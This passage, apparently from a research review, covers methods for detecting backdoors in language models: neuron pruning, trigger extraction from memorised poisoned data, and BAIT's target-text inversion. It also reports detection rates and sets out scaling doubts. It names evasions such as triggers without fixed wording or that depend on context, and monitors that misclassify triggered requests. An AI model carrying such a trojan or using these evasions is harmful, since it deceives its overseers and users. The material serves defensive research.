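DeCNIP chose the neurons using the gibberish strings, but weakening those neurons also disabled the original triggers. The two kinds of trigger therefore probably act through some of the same neurons. Another possible explanation is that the change makes the model refuse harmful requests more firmly, with or without a trigger. Running the same repair on a clean model and then attacking it with gibberish strings would help distinguish these explanations.

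### Extracting the trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to avoid searching through all possible phrases. Language models memorise some of their training data, and infected ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When an infected model is given only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, it often outputs a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

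The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings and looks for strings that recur in them. It then places short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks the pieces by three signals.

One signal comes from attention. When the trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the question pay it little attention. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the scanner calculates

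(1 / ((N − X) · X)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

where A(i, j) is the average attention from question token i to candidate token j over the heads of several layers. If two question tokens give two candidate tokens weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, the result is 0.02. An ordinary phrase might give 0.2. Lower values are more suspicious.

The other signals come from the outputs. A trigger makes the model more certain of its next words and less likely to write the words it would otherwise have written. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers. Much as in ABS, hidden layers help to find the trigger, but the scanner uses the model's behaviour to decide whether it is infected.

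This attention pattern is the opposite of the one in BERT, where other tokens attended to the trigger. The tasks may explain the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained most of their models to repeat a fixed insult regardless of the question, while Lyu and colleagues' classifiers had to assign one label to a whole review. The pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues found was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, where the answer still depends on the question. A detector built around one attention pattern could easily miss a trojan that produces the other.

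The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the scanner failed, it had usually lost the trigger before the last step, either because it did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because it ranked the trigger too low. Partial triggers often worked here too, so the scanner did not need to recover the exact phrase.

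Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context and has no fixed wording. A trigger without fixed wording would be a particular problem for a method that looks for repeated strings.

### Detecting a trojan from outputs alone

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model trained on the same target many times should continue that text once it is given the first token, even without the trigger.

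Suppose the target begins "Click this link for more information". Shen and colleagues add "Click" to the end of 20 harmless prompts and read the model's probabilities for the next token. A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt, perhaps "Click to explore" after a question about parks and "Click for a recipe" after one about cooking. An infected model might give "this" a probability above 0.9 for every prompt, and then do the same for "link". BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and reports a trojan if one of them leads to an unusually probable text regardless of the prompt. Zihan Wang, Rui Zhang and colleagues call this abnormal confidence a "sequence lock".

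BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights or hidden states. Three of its developers, Guanhong Tao, Shiqing Ma and Xiangyu Zhang, had worked on ABS. In tests on 153 models, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods, and it came first in TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score. According to Reese and colleagues, the tests included three closed OpenAI models that BAIT's developers had infected through the company's fine-tuning service. Methods that read hidden states could not have examined these three models.

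Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models.

| Model | Infected models | Detected by BAIT (%) | Detected by the Microsoft scanner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77 | 83 |

They found that BAIT often settled on a harmless text that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts were suspicious. The comparison comes from a competitor. BAIT's percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same sets.

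A more basic limit is that BAIT assumes a fixed target text, so it has no fixed text to find when a trojan inserts a different security hole into each program or answers whatever harmful request the user makes. Examining hidden layers may be most useful for these trojans, because the change in behaviour may have a consistent internal form even when the output text varies.

### From small models to the frontier

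Attention heads, hidden states and feed-forward neurons in language models can respond selectively to the trigger, so this finding from image networks carries over well. But the idea that the responding neurons are otherwise inactive does not hold for language models. The neurons Li and colleagues studied also matter for normal tasks, and a BERT head that attends to the trigger usually attends to something else in clean text.

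Triggered inputs also have separable representations in language models, but they don't always separate in the same way. Anthropic's triggered coding prompts formed a distinct group, while Li and colleagues' triggered requests moved towards harmless ones. A monitor that looks for signs of harmful content in the hidden state could catch the first kind but classify the second as harmless.

Repair by pruning has been tested on the widest range of model sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, but Llama 2 and Claude 2 both date from 2023. These experiments do not show whether the same methods would work on current frontier models. Outsiders usually cannot check because they lack access to those models' weights and hidden states.

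There is also reason to doubt that the results will scale. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to infect a language model stays nearly constant as the model grows. A large model trained on more data could therefore be infected by a far smaller share of its training data. In image networks, light poisoning made trojans harder to find in the hidden layers. The language-model experiments mostly planted trojans by fine-tuning on small, concentrated sets of examples or by editing weights, so they provide little evidence about trojans planted by a few hundred poisoned documents among the billions used to train a frontier model.
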